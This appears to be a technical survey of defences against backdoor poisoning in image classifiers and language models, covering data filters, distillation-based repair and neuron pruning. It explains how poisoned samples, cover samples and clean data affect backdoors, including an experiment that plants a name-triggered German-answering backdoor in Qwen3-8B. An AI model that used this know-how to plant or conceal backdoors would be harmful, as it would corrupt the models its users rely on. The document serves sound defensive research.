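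For the first check, PGRL averages the features of the trusted images in each class to get a prototype. It gives every training image a pseudo-label, roughly the class of the most similar prototype, and trains only on images whose pseudo-label matches the label in the dataset. This removes a cat image labelled "aeroplane" as long as its features still resemble those of other cat images.

Early in training, nearly all images may lie closest to the same prototype. PGRL therefore assigns the pseudo-labels of a whole mini-batch together. If S contains the features of the n images and C the k prototypes, it looks for a table of probabilities Q that maximises

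⟨Q, SCᵀ⟩ + ε · H(Q)

The first term rewards similarity between an image and its assigned prototype, and the entropy term H spreads the assignments out. Each row of Q must add up to 1, and each column must add up to n/k, which gives every class an equal share. Without the column condition, accuracy fell to 16% and the ASR rose to 99%.

The other check gives each image a weight between −1 and 1 according to how close its features are to those of trusted images in its labelled class. If q is the closeness score, every image with a score above a threshold τ gets a weight of 1. The rest get

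w = 2 · (q − q_min) / (τ − q_min) − 1

where q_min is the lowest score in the dataset. The default threshold gives 90% of the images full weight. An image whose score is halfway between q_min and τ gets a weight of 0 and has no influence, while one with a negative weight makes the network unlearn its label. The unlearning stops once the network no longer predicts that label, which prevents the loss from growing without limit.

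The pseudo-label check alone caught at least 95% of the poison when there were cover samples and at most 5% when there weren't. This fits the order in which the network learns. Cover samples keep the network clean long enough for its pseudo-labels to be right, whereas an ordinary trigger corrupts the features before the check is applied. The check is useless against clean-label poison because the pseudo-label and the label agree.

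The weights alone showed the opposite pattern, catching at least 91% of the poison in the two attacks without cover samples but only 7% with cover samples at 0.3%, where the final ASR was above 82%. Together, the two checks kept the ASR below 2% and accuracy above 91% in all six settings.

PGRL missed about 21 of the 150 poisoned images in the attack with cover samples at a 0.3% poisoning rate, and about 175 of the 2,500 in the clean-label attack at 5%. It also flagged between 1,000 and 1,500 clean images. Unlearning probably accounts for much of the low ASR, since 150 images with the corner pattern were enough to produce an ASR of 99% in an undefended model.

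PGRL took 4.4 hours, compared with 3.8 for ordinary training, 8.4 for ASD and 9.2 for DBD. With one trusted image per class instead of ten, it still caught 99% of the corner-pattern poison and the ASR was 1%, but accuracy fell to 87% because it unlearned more clean images. For data augmentation, PGRL normally makes six altered copies of each image and takes a majority vote on the pseudo-label. With only one copy, accuracy fell to 67%. An attacker who knows how PGRL works can bypass it, although the resulting trigger also fools models trained on clean data.

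### Cumulative entropy and clustering

Two newer methods need no trusted images. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* keeps the images about which the network stays uncertain over many epochs. Averaging alone did not remove all the poison for stealthier attacks such as WaNet, so the full method, ABCS, adds some steps:

1. The network trains for ten epochs. ABCS sets the entropy threshold to the average entropy of the images it classifies correctly, and the number of images above this threshold becomes the size of the final subset.
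2. For 40 more epochs, the network trains on the whole dataset and then partly unlearns the images with above-average entropy. After each epoch, ABCS rescales all the entropies to between 0 and 1 and adds them to a running total.
3. A new network trains from scratch on the images with the highest totals.

The unlearning step replaces each hard label with a nearly uniform one. With ten classes and the default setting, the labelled class gets a target probability of 0.19 and each of the others gets 0.09. This raises the entropy of the network's predictions on the uncertain images, most of which are clean, and so separates them further from the poisoned images, which already have low entropy. A penalty on changes to the weights stops the network from forgetting everything else.

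On CIFAR-10 with a 5% poisoning rate, ABCS kept between 54% and 58% of the images. For four of eight attacks, the subset contained no poisoned images. The worst case was Adaptive-Blend, where about 150 of the 2,500 poisoned images stayed in and made up 0.54% of the subset. The ASR for this attack was 5.7% with ABCS, compared with 34.8% with ASD. ABCS's average ASR over the eight attacks was 1.8%. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the lowest for which the paper reports results, a few more poisoned images got in and the ASR stayed below 5%. It is unknown whether the method would work at 0.3%, and the slower learning at low rates is a reason for doubt.

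The method discards a lot of clean data to achieve this, but it still reached 94.8% accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, about the same as ordinary training. The share of data it keeps ranges from about 33% of GTSRB to 82% of Tiny-ImageNet, so no single fixed share would have suited both.

In *CSC*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose Cluster Segregation Concealment, which looks for poisoned images by clustering their features. After each of the first ten epochs, it compresses the features from the layer before the output and runs DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points without needing the number of groups in advance. At this stage, clean images tend to merge into one large cluster, while poisoned ones form a small separate one. CSC flags smaller clusters that contain either one class or all the classes, and combines the flagged images from all ten epochs.

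The method then finishes training as usual, so the network still learns the backdoor. To repair it, the method moves the flagged images to a new class (class 11 for CIFAR-10), freezes the feature extractor and retrains only the last layer for ten epochs. The network still detects the trigger, but now assigns images containing it to the extra class instead of "aeroplane".

Shi and colleagues report an average ASR of 0.02% across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, with an accuracy of 94.4%, compared with 94.7% without a defence. Training took 35 minutes instead of 29. In every test, at least 98% of the flagged images were poisoned. CSC flagged at least 94% of the poisoned images in nine attacks and 84.6% in Adaptive-Blend, whose ASR was still zero. A plausible reason is that the missed images have features similar to the flagged ones, so the retrained layer assigns them to the extra class too.

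A low ASR in these tests does not mean that the network classifies triggered pictures correctly, since a triggered picture of a cat ends up in class 11. Guo and colleagues found that feature distances failed at a poisoning rate of 0.3% with cover samples. CSC's tests at different poisoning rates leave out this case, because they went no lower than 1% and covered only attacks without cover samples. *Backdoor Defense via Enhanced Splitting and Trap Isolation* raises the broader objection that poisoned samples can lie within the clean distribution, where methods that look for outliers will not find them. The comparison with other defences also looks unreliable, since ASD reached 51.9% accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 in these tests but 93.8% in its developers' own.

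### Confusion training

In confusion training, a defence by Qi and colleagues, the defender first trains a network on the suspect data, then trains it further on trusted images with random wrong labels. The wrong labels make the network forget how to classify clean images, but the link between trigger and target class remains because none of the trusted images has a trigger. An image is suspect if the network predicts the same class for it before and after the further training.

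Confusion training needs enough wrong labels to overwrite the clean task. With 2,000 trusted images, Guo and colleagues found that it flagged nearly all the poisoned images in all three attacks and almost no clean ones, with an ASR below 9% and accuracy above 91%. With the 100 images that PGRL uses, it flagged between 23% and 69% of the clean data, and accuracy fell below 88% in every test. Presumably the network could memorise 100 wrong labels and still classify most other images as before. The table's figures for confusion training come from this smaller set, which is too small for the method to work as intended.

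Even so, confusion training has trouble with some clean-label attacks. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, a tenth of the target class. It lowered the ASR of the Narcissus attack, which uses an optimised trigger, from 91% to 10%. In three other attacks, the poisoned images are selected from the target class because some images contribute much more to the attack than others. Against these, the ASR stayed at 57%, 76% and 81%.

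SAGE, the paper's proposed method, uses two verified clean images per class and two images that an expert has confirmed are poisoned. It compares each training image with these 22 images and removes it if it resembles the poisoned ones more than the clean ones. The attack success rate (ASR) was 13% for Narcissus and between 27% and 46% for the other attacks, so SAGE helps but doesn't solve the problem. A defender also has to find two poisoned images before using it.

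Collecting 2,000 trusted images is difficult when the poisoned images have correct labels. Han, Atefi and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the poisoned images in attacks that alter the image but not the label. If a defender drew 2,000 images from a dataset with 1% of such poison, about 20 would be poisoned, and annotators with that miss rate would pass about 17 of them. A draw of 100 images would contain one poisoned image on average. PGRL requires vetting fewer images, but each prototype is an average of ten, so a single poisoned image would make up a tenth of a prototype.

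### How much leftover poison matters

Attacks differ greatly in how many poisoned images they need. In Guo and colleagues' tests without a defence, 150 poisoned images produced an ASR of 99% for the corner pattern, 70% for the clean-label attack and 51% for Adaptive-Blend. The 147 corner-pattern images that *Anti-Backdoor Learning* missed at 0.3% are therefore almost as dangerous as the original 150. The 125 that it missed at 5% would probably also be enough to implant the backdoor if the defender only deleted the rest and retrained. The ASR in that test was below 10% because the method used the 2,375 images it had caught to unlearn the trigger.

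Yet the roughly 150 Adaptive-Blend images that ABCS left in the training set produced an ASR of only 5.7%, although they made up more than 0.3% of the data. The reason may be that the two studies used different trigger strengths, or that ABCS keeps many of the cover samples, since the network is less certain about them, and these continue to weaken the link between the trigger and the target class. In that case, the number of remaining poisoned images isn't enough to predict the ASR, which also depends on what else the filter kept.

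*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) is a much stronger example of this, in language models. The researchers instructed a small model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it write lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on 5,000 of them never answered in German. Adding 100,000 clean lists for other users created a backdoor, and the model then answered 72% of questions from Michael in German and none from anyone else.

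The additional training does not explain this, since the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone still gave 0%. Twenty times as many poisoned lists gave at most 4%. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed the names from all the prompts. It also disappeared when they replaced the ordinary lists with general instructions, so the clean data has to resemble the poison in everything except the trigger and the behaviour.

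Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, and the network attributes the German to the task because the task is the larger feature. Clean lists without the name rule this out and leave only the trigger. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean samples, the share of the behaviour that the network learns is

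L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean samples match the poisoned task, and the constants a and c describe how strongly training resists a change. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 to illustrate the German experiment. For 5,000 poisoned samples, L is 0.03 with no clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 matching clean samples.

The same formula roughly estimates the effect of a partial filter. With 2,500 poisoned and 47,500 matching clean samples, L is 0.61. A filter that removes half of the poisoned samples lowers L only to 0.45, while one that removes 95%, leaving 125, lowers it to 0.08. L stays at 0.08 even if the second filter also removes half of the clean samples. With this much clean data, L depends mainly on how many poisoned samples remain, and adding or removing clean ones makes little difference. The constants do not apply to image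 classifiers, where 125 samples with a simple trigger can be plenty to implant a backdoor.

An image experiment in the same study is closer to the running example. It trained a small network on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch and the false label 7, and on correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The network then classified 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, while adding the same number of other clean digits lowered it to 6.2%. With either addition, the network classified patched digits from 0 to 4 as 7 almost every time, so the clean 0s to 4s spread an existing backdoor to classes that the attacker had never poisoned.

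Clarke and colleagues did not test a filter, but a typical image dataset already contains many clean images that match the poisoned ones. Filtering it should therefore still weaken a backdoor, though by less than the number of removed samples suggests. The remaining clean images don't protect the network by outnumbering the poisoned ones, unless poisoned samples are very rare. Clarke and colleagues mention an earlier finding that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor language models of very different sizes, however much clean data there was. In the German experiment, however, the effect weakened again once the average mini-batch contained less than one poisoned sample, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones to learn the backdoor at all.

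The finding matters most for a defender who checks data in pieces. Suppose a filter gives uncertain results for 5,000 samples from one supplier, and the defender tests them by training a trial model on those samples alone. The trial model may look harmless, and the backdoor may appear only after the defender merges the samples with the rest of the data. A trial has to use the same mixture as the final training, and even then the defender will see the backdoor only if a test input contains the trigger.

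## Repairing a model by distillation between two networks

A defender who has only a finished model and a small trusted clean set can fine-tune the model on that set, but its loss there is often already low. Distillation trains one network, the student, to match the outputs or internal activity of another, the teacher, so training can still reduce the difference between them.

### Soft targets, temperature and divergence

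Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used distillation to compress large networks into small ones. A label gives only the class of a picture, but the probabilities predicted by the large network, or teacher, can also show that a particular cat looks more like a dog than a truck. On MNIST, the large network made 67 test errors, while a small network made 146 when trained on labels alone and 74 when also trained to match the large network's predictions.

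A teacher can also pass on knowledge about images the student never sees. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used for distillation. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected its bias against that class. A defender with few images can benefit from this, but a suspect teacher might pass on its backdoor in the same way.

The last layer of a classifier produces a score zᵢ for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

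pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher value spreads the probability more evenly. If the teacher's scores are 6 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck", the probabilities are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002 at T = 1, and 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039 at T = 2.

The usual measure of the difference between teacher and student is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ · log(pₖ/qₖ)

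where P holds the teacher's probabilities and Q the student's. It is zero only if the two agree on every class, and swapping P and Q generally changes it.

Suppose the student's scores are 6 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and 3 for "truck". Both networks give "cat" a probability of 0.95, so both have a cross-entropy of 0.05 on the label "cat". The KL divergence between them is still above zero because they give "dog" and "truck" different probabilities. It is 0.14 − 0.01 = 0.13 at T = 1, and rises to 0.26 − 0.06 = 0.20 at T = 2 because the higher temperature makes the small probabilities larger.

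### When a backdoored teacher is harmless

A backdoored teacher behaves normally on clean images, so *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) trains a student on a suspect model's predictions for such images, which don't need labels. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on ImageNet in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*. Four well-known attacks had an ASR of 96% to 100% in the teacher and below 1% in smaller students distilled on clean images. But backdoors that the researchers designed to survive distillation kept an ASR above 94%.

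The evidence on ordinary backdoors is also mixed. *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model* (2024) reports that students with a structure similar to the teacher's kept most of the backdoor under ordinary distillation. Similar structure doesn't fully explain this, since the students in the ImageNet tests also came from the teacher's family of networks. The images must also be truly clean. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, found that poisoned distillation data can give a student a backdoor even if the teacher has none.

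Training a new student takes a lot of data. Lee and colleagues used ImageNet, which has over a million training images, and a defender with 2,500 can't train an accurate network that way. The student therefore usually starts as a copy of the suspect model, so it already has the backdoor. If the teacher is the same unchanged model, their outputs match on every image, the divergence is zero, and distillation only keeps the student as it is.

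*BeDKD* (Wu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measured roughly this case in text classifiers. Across six attacks on the film-review dataset SST-2, fine-tuning on clean text left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 66.53%, while plain distillation from the poisoned model left 92.91%. For distillation to help, either the teacher must respond to the trigger differently from the student, or training must treat the two networks differently.

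### Neural Attention Distillation

In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), by Li and colleagues, the defender copies the suspect model, fine-tunes the copy on the clean images so that it differs from the original, and freezes it as the teacher. The original backdoored model is the student, and it trains on the same images to match both the labels and the teacher's attention maps.

An attention map shows how active a layer is at each position in the picture. An image network's layer has C channels, each of which looks for one kind of feature everywhere in the picture and so produces a grid of numbers, Fᵢ. NAD squares these numbers and adds them up over the channels:

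A(F) = Σᵢ |Fᵢ|²

It scales each map to length 1, so only the pattern matters, and minimises

CE + β · Σₗ ‖ A(Fₗ teacher)/‖A(Fₗ teacher)‖ − A(Fₗ student)/‖A(Fₗ student)‖ ‖

The sum runs over three depths in the network, and β sets the strength of the matching.

Summing over the channels turned out to be essential. When Li and colleagues instead matched the raw activity channel by channel, the ASR of a BadNets attack stayed at 98.44%, compared with 3.81% for attention maps. Clean images barely activate the backdoor neurons, so teacher and student already nearly agree on those channels, and matching them one by one changes little. In a summed map, a mismatch at one position affects all the channels active there, including backdoor neurons that respond faintly. If the map sums squared activity, the gradient for each channel is proportional to its own activity and vanishes when the channel is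 inactive, so Li and colleagues can't be quite right that the mismatch also affects neurons that clean images don't activate.

With a clean set 5% the size of the training data, NAD lowered the average ASR over six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. With a 1% set, the ASR was still 35.93%. Li and colleagues chose β separately for each attack, which isn't possible for a defender who doesn't know the attack. They suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls below an acceptable level.

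The teacher often retains much of its backdoor. Against a clean-label attack, fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 75.08%. NAD's teacher gets only that kind of fine-tuning, but NAD reduced the student's ASR to 9.18%. Li and colleagues explain that fine-tuning weakens the response to the trigger and strengthens the response to normal features. The clean images also rarely activate what remains of the teacher's backdoor, so the student learns little of it.

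The matching may also help simply by disrupting the student. In a BadNets test, the student's accuracy was only 47.25% after one epoch, with an ASR of 1.36%. After five epochs, accuracy had recovered to 81.55% and the ASR was 4.21%. Plain fine-tuning does nothing comparable to push the network away from its old weights.

A teacher with no backdoor isn't necessarily better. Li and colleagues trained several such teachers from scratch on the 5% of clean data, and these reached only 61% to 65% accuracy. Distilling from them still brought the ASR of a BadNets student below 5%, but the student's accuracy dropped to between 75% and 79%.

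NAD can also pass the backdoor from teacher to student. When the unchanged suspect model was the teacher and the fine-tuned copy was the student, the ASR fell only slightly. Training for 20 epochs made the student overfit to its partly repaired teacher, so Li and colleagues recommend stopping once validation accuracy no longer improves. Repeating the procedure did not help, and in some cases raised the ASR by about two percentage points.

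Later methods change what the student has to match. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* (ARGD), have the student match the relations between the teacher's attention maps. Ying and Wu (2023), in *NBA*, add images with small distortions that push the student towards wrong answers and often activate the backdoor. The student must respond to each distorted image as the teacher responds to the clean one. In Ying and Wu's tests with 5% clean data, the average ASR was 4.68% for NAD, 2.77% for ARGD and 1.52% for NBA. With 1% clean data, NBA did worse than ARGD.

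### NT-ML: learning from the classes that are not the label

NT-ML (non-target label training and mutual learning) requires the suspect dataset, control over training and a small clean set. Huo and Wolter (2025) base the method on the observation that a network with a backdoor assigns a triggered picture of a dog to the attacker's class but usually ranks "dog" second. In their BadNets test, the correct class was among the top two for more than 80% of triggered images.

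The method first trains a network on the whole dataset in the ordinary way. It then trains a second network on the first one's predictions, leaving out the class in each sample's label. "Non-target" refers to that label, so the defender doesn't have to know which class the attacker chose. With t as the labelled class, the new training target is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ≠ₜ exp(zⱼ), for every class i other than t

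Suppose a cat picture with the square is labelled "aeroplane". If the first network gives "aeroplane" 0.97, "cat" 0.02 and the other classes 0.01 in total, the target becomes 0.67 for "cat" and 0.33 for the rest. Training on a poisoned image now mostly teaches the correct class. In a clean-label attack, this step removes the correct label, but it also stops reinforcing the link between that label and the trigger.

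On its own, this step weakens the backdoor only a little. On CIFAR-10, the average ASR fell by 16.12 percentage points, from 94.43% to 78.31%. More than half of that drop came from the label-consistent attack, whose ASR fell from 99.97% to 45.89%, while the ASRs of the other five attacks fell by between 3 and 15 points. The average fell by 13.20 points on GTSRB and 10.67 on CIFAR-100. The step added roughly 70% to the training time on CIFAR-10.

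In the last stage, both networks train on the clean set and learn from each other. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Mutual Learning*, had shown that networks can improve together like this without a strong, fixed teacher. In NT-ML, the second network is the student and minimises

0.6 · KL + 0.4 · CE

where KL is its divergence from the first network's predictions over all classes, at a temperature of 2. Meanwhile, the first network minimises the squared difference between its internal activity and the student's, plus 2 · CE. The more accurate network thus passes on its predictions, and the one with the weaker backdoor passes on its internal activity. The defender keeps the student.

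Huo and Wolter also tried one-way teaching. Accuracy and attack success rate both stayed high when the normally trained network was the fixed teacher, and both were low when the roles were reversed. Mutual learning kept accuracy high and lowered the attack success rate.

The six attacks were BadNets, WaNet, BPP (which slightly reduces the number of colours), and three clean-label attacks: label-consistent, Refool (which adds reflections) and Narcissus. The first three poisoned 10% of the data, and the others poisoned 80% of the target class. The baselines were fine-tuning; NAD; fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean images leave inactive; Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which removes neurons unusually sensitive to small changes; and FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that shrinks unusually large weights. Every defence had clean images amounting to 5% of the training set.

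The table gives average clean accuracy and ASR. Refool is missing for CIFAR-100 because the attack failed there. Three of the printed averages do not match the individual results (fine-tuning on GTSRB and CIFAR-100, and ANP on CIFAR-100), so the table uses recalculated values.

| | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.1% / 94.4% | 97.0% / 77.8% | 71.6% / 83.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 84.4% / 13.2% | 97.1% / 30.5% | 59.8% / 5.6% |
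| Fine-pruning | 89.1% / 20.7% | 97.2% / 11.2% | 64.4% / 5.1% |
| NAD | 86.9% / 12.0% | 97.0% / 25.1% | 60.8% / 3.3% |
| ANP | 88.0% / 11.8% | 95.9% / 13.2% | 67.2% / 26.9% |
| FT-SAM | 88.7% / 16.0% | 97.2% / 8.5% | 59.3% / 7.3% |
| NT-ML | 88.0% / 3.3% | 96.6% / 3.8% | 66.3% / 3.9% |

NAD's ASR on CIFAR-100 was slightly lower than NT-ML's, although Huo and Wolter describe NT-ML's as the lowest on all three datasets. NAD also lost over five more points of accuracy there. NT-ML's real advantage is that it never failed outright. Its highest ASR was 9.70%, whereas on CIFAR-10 the label-consistent attack still had an ASR of 44.86% against NAD and 81.37% against FT-SAM, and Narcissus had 53.73% against ANP. However, the comparison favours NT-ML because the five baselines repair a finished model and do not use the suspect dataset.

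After NT-ML, the network classified only 43.67% of the Refool images on CIFAR-10 correctly, despite an ASR of 3.62%.

Matching raw activity worked slightly better than matching attention maps in NT-ML, with an average ASR of 3.30% against 3.49%. This seems to contradict the NAD result, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence. The methods also differ, because in NT-ML the student learns from predictions as well, and the teacher is the one that matches internal activity.

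### BeDKD: distilling in opposite directions

BeDKD also uses the suspect training set, but only to find a few poisoned samples. Wu, Wen and colleagues tested it on BERT, a language model they trained to classify short texts.

As in confusion training, the defender makes a copy of the backdoored model forget the clean task by training it on clean texts with wrong labels. Wrong labels alone also damaged the backdoor, so the loss has a second part, with a weight of 0.7, that keeps the copy's predictions and last hidden layer close to the original's. The defender then compares the two models on each training text:

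d(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ |p(k|x) − p′(k|x)|

Here K is the number of classes, and p and p′ are the probabilities from the original and the copy. Suppose the original gives a clean film review a 0.98 probability of being "positive" and the copy gives it 0.15. Then d is 0.83. If a trigger makes the original give 0.99 and the copy still gives 0.97, d is 0.02. A text with d below 0.1 counts as poisoned.

On SST-2, the average true positive rate was about 79% and the false positive rate about 1.3%. With wrong labels alone, the rates were 38% and 14%. In an attack that rewrites sentences in a particular style, half of the poisoned texts went undetected. BeDKD can tolerate these misses because the repair uses only 32 poisoned samples, so false alarms matter more.

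For the repair, the backdoored model is the frozen teacher and another copy of it is the student. Training alternates between two steps:

- On clean texts, it minimises L = 0.3 · CE + 0.7 · D, where D is the difference between the two networks' predictions and last hidden layers. This preserves the clean task.
- On the poisoned texts, it minimises −L, which pushes the student away from both the attacker's labels and the teacher's response to the trigger.

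With 320 clean samples per class, the average attack success rate over six attacks fell from 95.95% to 1.79% on SST-2. It fell to 1.27% on OLID, a set of offensive and inoffensive tweets, and to 0.81% on AGNews, a set of news articles. The best of five other defences left average success rates of 27.25%, 17.61% and 3.34% on the three datasets, respectively. Clean accuracy stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of the undefended model's average or rose above it.

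More clean data didn't always help. With 640 clean samples per class on SST-2, the ASR of the style attack rose from 4.86% to 10.09%, because the 32 poisoned texts then had less influence. With 80 per class, no ASR exceeded 1.94%, but accuracy fell to 85.09% in the worst case. The clean texts can also come from other sources. On OLID, clean text from a hate-speech dataset gave an average ASR of 1.02%, and text written by GPT-4o gave 1.54%.

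### Clean data and shared backdoors

| | NAD | NT-ML | BeDKD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the suspect training set | No | Yes | Yes |
| Clean data in the main tests | 5% of the training set | 5% of the training set | 320 samples per class |
| Teacher | Fine-tuned copy, frozen | Normally trained network, keeps learning | Backdoored model, frozen |
| Source of the difference | Fine-tuning | Training without the labelled class | Opposite losses on clean and poisoned samples |

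On CIFAR-10, 5% is 2,500 images, while BeDKD used 640 texts for the two classes of SST-2. These figures aren't directly comparable, because BERT has already learned much about language before this training. With clean images amounting to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, NT-ML's worst result was still better than the worst result of any of the five baselines, including NAD. But only NAD can be used by someone who has just the model and clean images.

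In all three methods, both networks can start with a working backdoor. NAD relies on fine-tuning to weaken the teacher's backdoor enough before distillation. In NT-ML, both networks have a high ASR in most cases when mutual learning begins, but the CIFAR-10 results provide little evidence about whether the exchange itself removes a shared backdoor. Fine-tuning alone already brought the ASR of four of the six attacks below 4% on that dataset, and the label-consistent attack, where NT-ML gained most, was the one whose ASR the non-target step had already halved. GTSRB provides better evidence, because the BPP attack still had an ASR of 76.34% after the non-target step and 67.06% after plain fine-tuning, but 1.15% after mutual learning.

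BeDKD depends least on a clean teacher, since it uses the teacher's backdoor as an example of what the student should avoid. *TMT* (2026), a defence for models that control robots, also starts with two copies of the same backdoored model. The frozen teacher receives only the clean view of a scene, so its backdoor never activates, and the student must choose the same action whether or not the trigger is visible. The defender must be able to produce inputs with the trigger, just as BeDKD has to find some in the training data. A defender with only clean images has no such inputs and must weaken the backdoor in one network before the other can learn from it.

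## CL-Guard: two networks that share weights and protect critical neurons

CL-Guard weakens a backdoor by switching off the neurons that contribute least to predictions on clean images. Xiao and colleagues published it in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, one of the main AI conferences. It suits a defender who has a finished model and a trusted clean set of 1% to 10% of the training data. The method has three stages:

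1. It scores each neuron by its contribution to predictions on clean images and uses the scores to choose a critical set of 60% of the neurons.
2. It masks the other neurons, which sets their output to zero, and trains the critical ones on the clean images.
3. It trains two overlapping networks together, one with some of the weights and one with all of them, to recover accuracy without reviving the backdoor.

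The method relies on backdoor neurons being nearly inactive on clean images and very sensitive to the trigger. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) found such neurons in backdoored networks for face and speech recognition. They also built an attack that makes the network use the same neurons for the clean task and the backdoor. Against this attack, scores from clean images would not reliably show which neurons are safe.

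### Scoring and grading neurons

The contribution score comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for explaining a network's predictions. It starts at the output and works backwards, dividing each neuron's score among the neurons that feed into it. If neuron k has the score Rₖ, neuron j in the layer below receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ wⱼₖ · (aⱼ − ãⱼ) / Σᵢ wᵢₖ · aᵢ ] · Rₖ

Here wⱼₖ is the weight from j to k, aⱼ is the activity of neuron j, and the sum over i covers all the neurons that feed into k. The term ãⱼ is an estimate of how much of the activity is interference.

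Suppose k has a score of 2 and receives input from two neurons. The first has a weight of 0.5, an activity of 4 and an interference of 1. The second has a weight of 1, an activity of 2 and no interference. The denominator is 0.5 · 4 + 1 · 2 = 4, so the first neuron scores 0.75 and the second scores 1. Without the correction for interference, both would score 1. A backdoor neuron whose activity is close to zero on clean images gets a score close to zero.

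CL-Guard then turns the scores into grades:

1. For each clean image, it ranks the neurons in a layer by score. The top quarter get grade 2, the next quarter grade 1, and the bottom half grade 0.
2. For each class, a neuron gets grade 0 if it had that grade on at least half of the images. Otherwise it gets grade 2 if it had more 2s than 1s, and grade 1 if it did not.
3. For the whole model, a neuron gets the highest grade it has in any class.

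The printed condition for grade 1 on a single image has its two limits swapped, so no score can meet it, but the intended rule is clear.

With 10% of CIFAR-10, the defender has 500 clean pictures of cats. If a neuron has grade 0 on 200 of them, grade 1 on 120 and grade 2 on 180, its grade for cats is 2. Its grade for the whole model is then also 2, even if it contributes nothing to the other nine classes.

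Xiao and colleagues present the model-level grade as protection against backdoor neurons that are very active in the target class, but taking a neuron's highest grade across classes seems to do the opposite. A backdoor neuron that also helps to recognise clean aeroplanes needs grade 2 in only that class to count as important everywhere. The rule makes sense for preserving accuracy, since a neuron that detects wings may matter for aeroplanes alone. But any protection against the backdoor has to come from using clean images, which never contain the trigger.

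### The critical set and sparse training

Typically, about 30% of the neurons have grade 2, which is too few to keep the model accurate. CL-Guard therefore adds randomly chosen grade 1 neurons to these until the set contains 60% of all neurons, then measures the model's accuracy with only that set. It repeats the random selection and keeps the set with the highest accuracy. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) counts 4,810 neurons in a ResNet-18. For that network, the set would contain about 1,443 grade 2 neurons and 1,443 grade 1 neurons, and the remaining 1,924 would be masked.

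The search uses only clean accuracy, which does not reveal a backdoor. So a backdoor neuron that has reached grade 1 is about as likely to enter the set as any other grade-1 neuron that contributes equally little to accuracy.

The justification for 60% is weak. Xiao and colleagues write that pruned models perform best at a pruning ratio of 0.6, but a pruning ratio normally means the share removed, so 0.6 would leave 40%. The study they cite for this claim is about how the amount of training data affects accuracy.

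During sparse training, CL-Guard multiplies each layer's output by a mask that is 1 for critical neurons and 0 for the rest, so only the critical neurons contribute to classifying the clean images. Xiao and colleagues expect this to strengthen the critical neurons' weights and weaken those of the masked neurons.

Masking alone can't do the second of these. *To prune, or not to prune* (Zhu and Gupta, 2017) explains that masked weights get no updates from training because they take no part in the forward calculation. The weights of a masked backdoor neuron therefore stay the same, unless training also includes a general penalty on large weights. Sparse training may still damage the backdoor, because the critical neurons in later layers change and may no longer respond to the backdoor neurons in the same way.

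### Two networks with one set of weights

Sparse training on so few images costs accuracy, and some backdoor neurons may have entered the critical set. The third stage is meant to fix both problems with a pair of networks. The sparse network, S-Net, uses only the feature-extractor weights that a mask M selects:

W_S = M ⊙ W

The symbol ⊙ means that each weight is multiplied by its entry in the mask, which is 0 or 1. The auxiliary network, A-Net, uses all of W. The two networks share the same stored weights, so changing a selected weight affects both. Only their classifiers, the last layers, are separate. S-Net's classifier comes from sparse training, and A-Net's comes from the original, suspect model. After training, the defender keeps S-Net.

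CL-Guard's design closely resembles a compression method from *Dynamic Collective Intelligence Learning* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2021). Xiao and colleagues do not cite that paper, but its formulas help to interpret CL-Guard's. Kim and colleagues use the name "S-net" for the full network, while CL-Guard uses "S-Net" for the sparse one. Because the two networks share weights, they need hardly more memory than one, but they do need two forward and two backward passes. Kim and colleagues report that training took about 1.5 times as long as with a comparable single-network method.

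The mask now applies to individual weights instead of whole neurons. Every K training steps, CL-Guard selects the largest weights and no longer uses the contribution scores directly. Xiao and colleagues reason that the weights of critical neurons are among the largest after sparse training anyway, so they do not fix those weights in the mask.

This step looks risky because *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) found that neurons with larger weights tend to be more strongly related to the backdoor. If sparse training leaves the masked neurons' weights unchanged, a rule that selects large weights could restore some of those neurons. The two findings don't directly contradict each other, since Zhu and colleagues measured whole neurons and CL-Guard ranks single weights. But Xiao and colleagues do not report how many backdoor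 neurons return this way.

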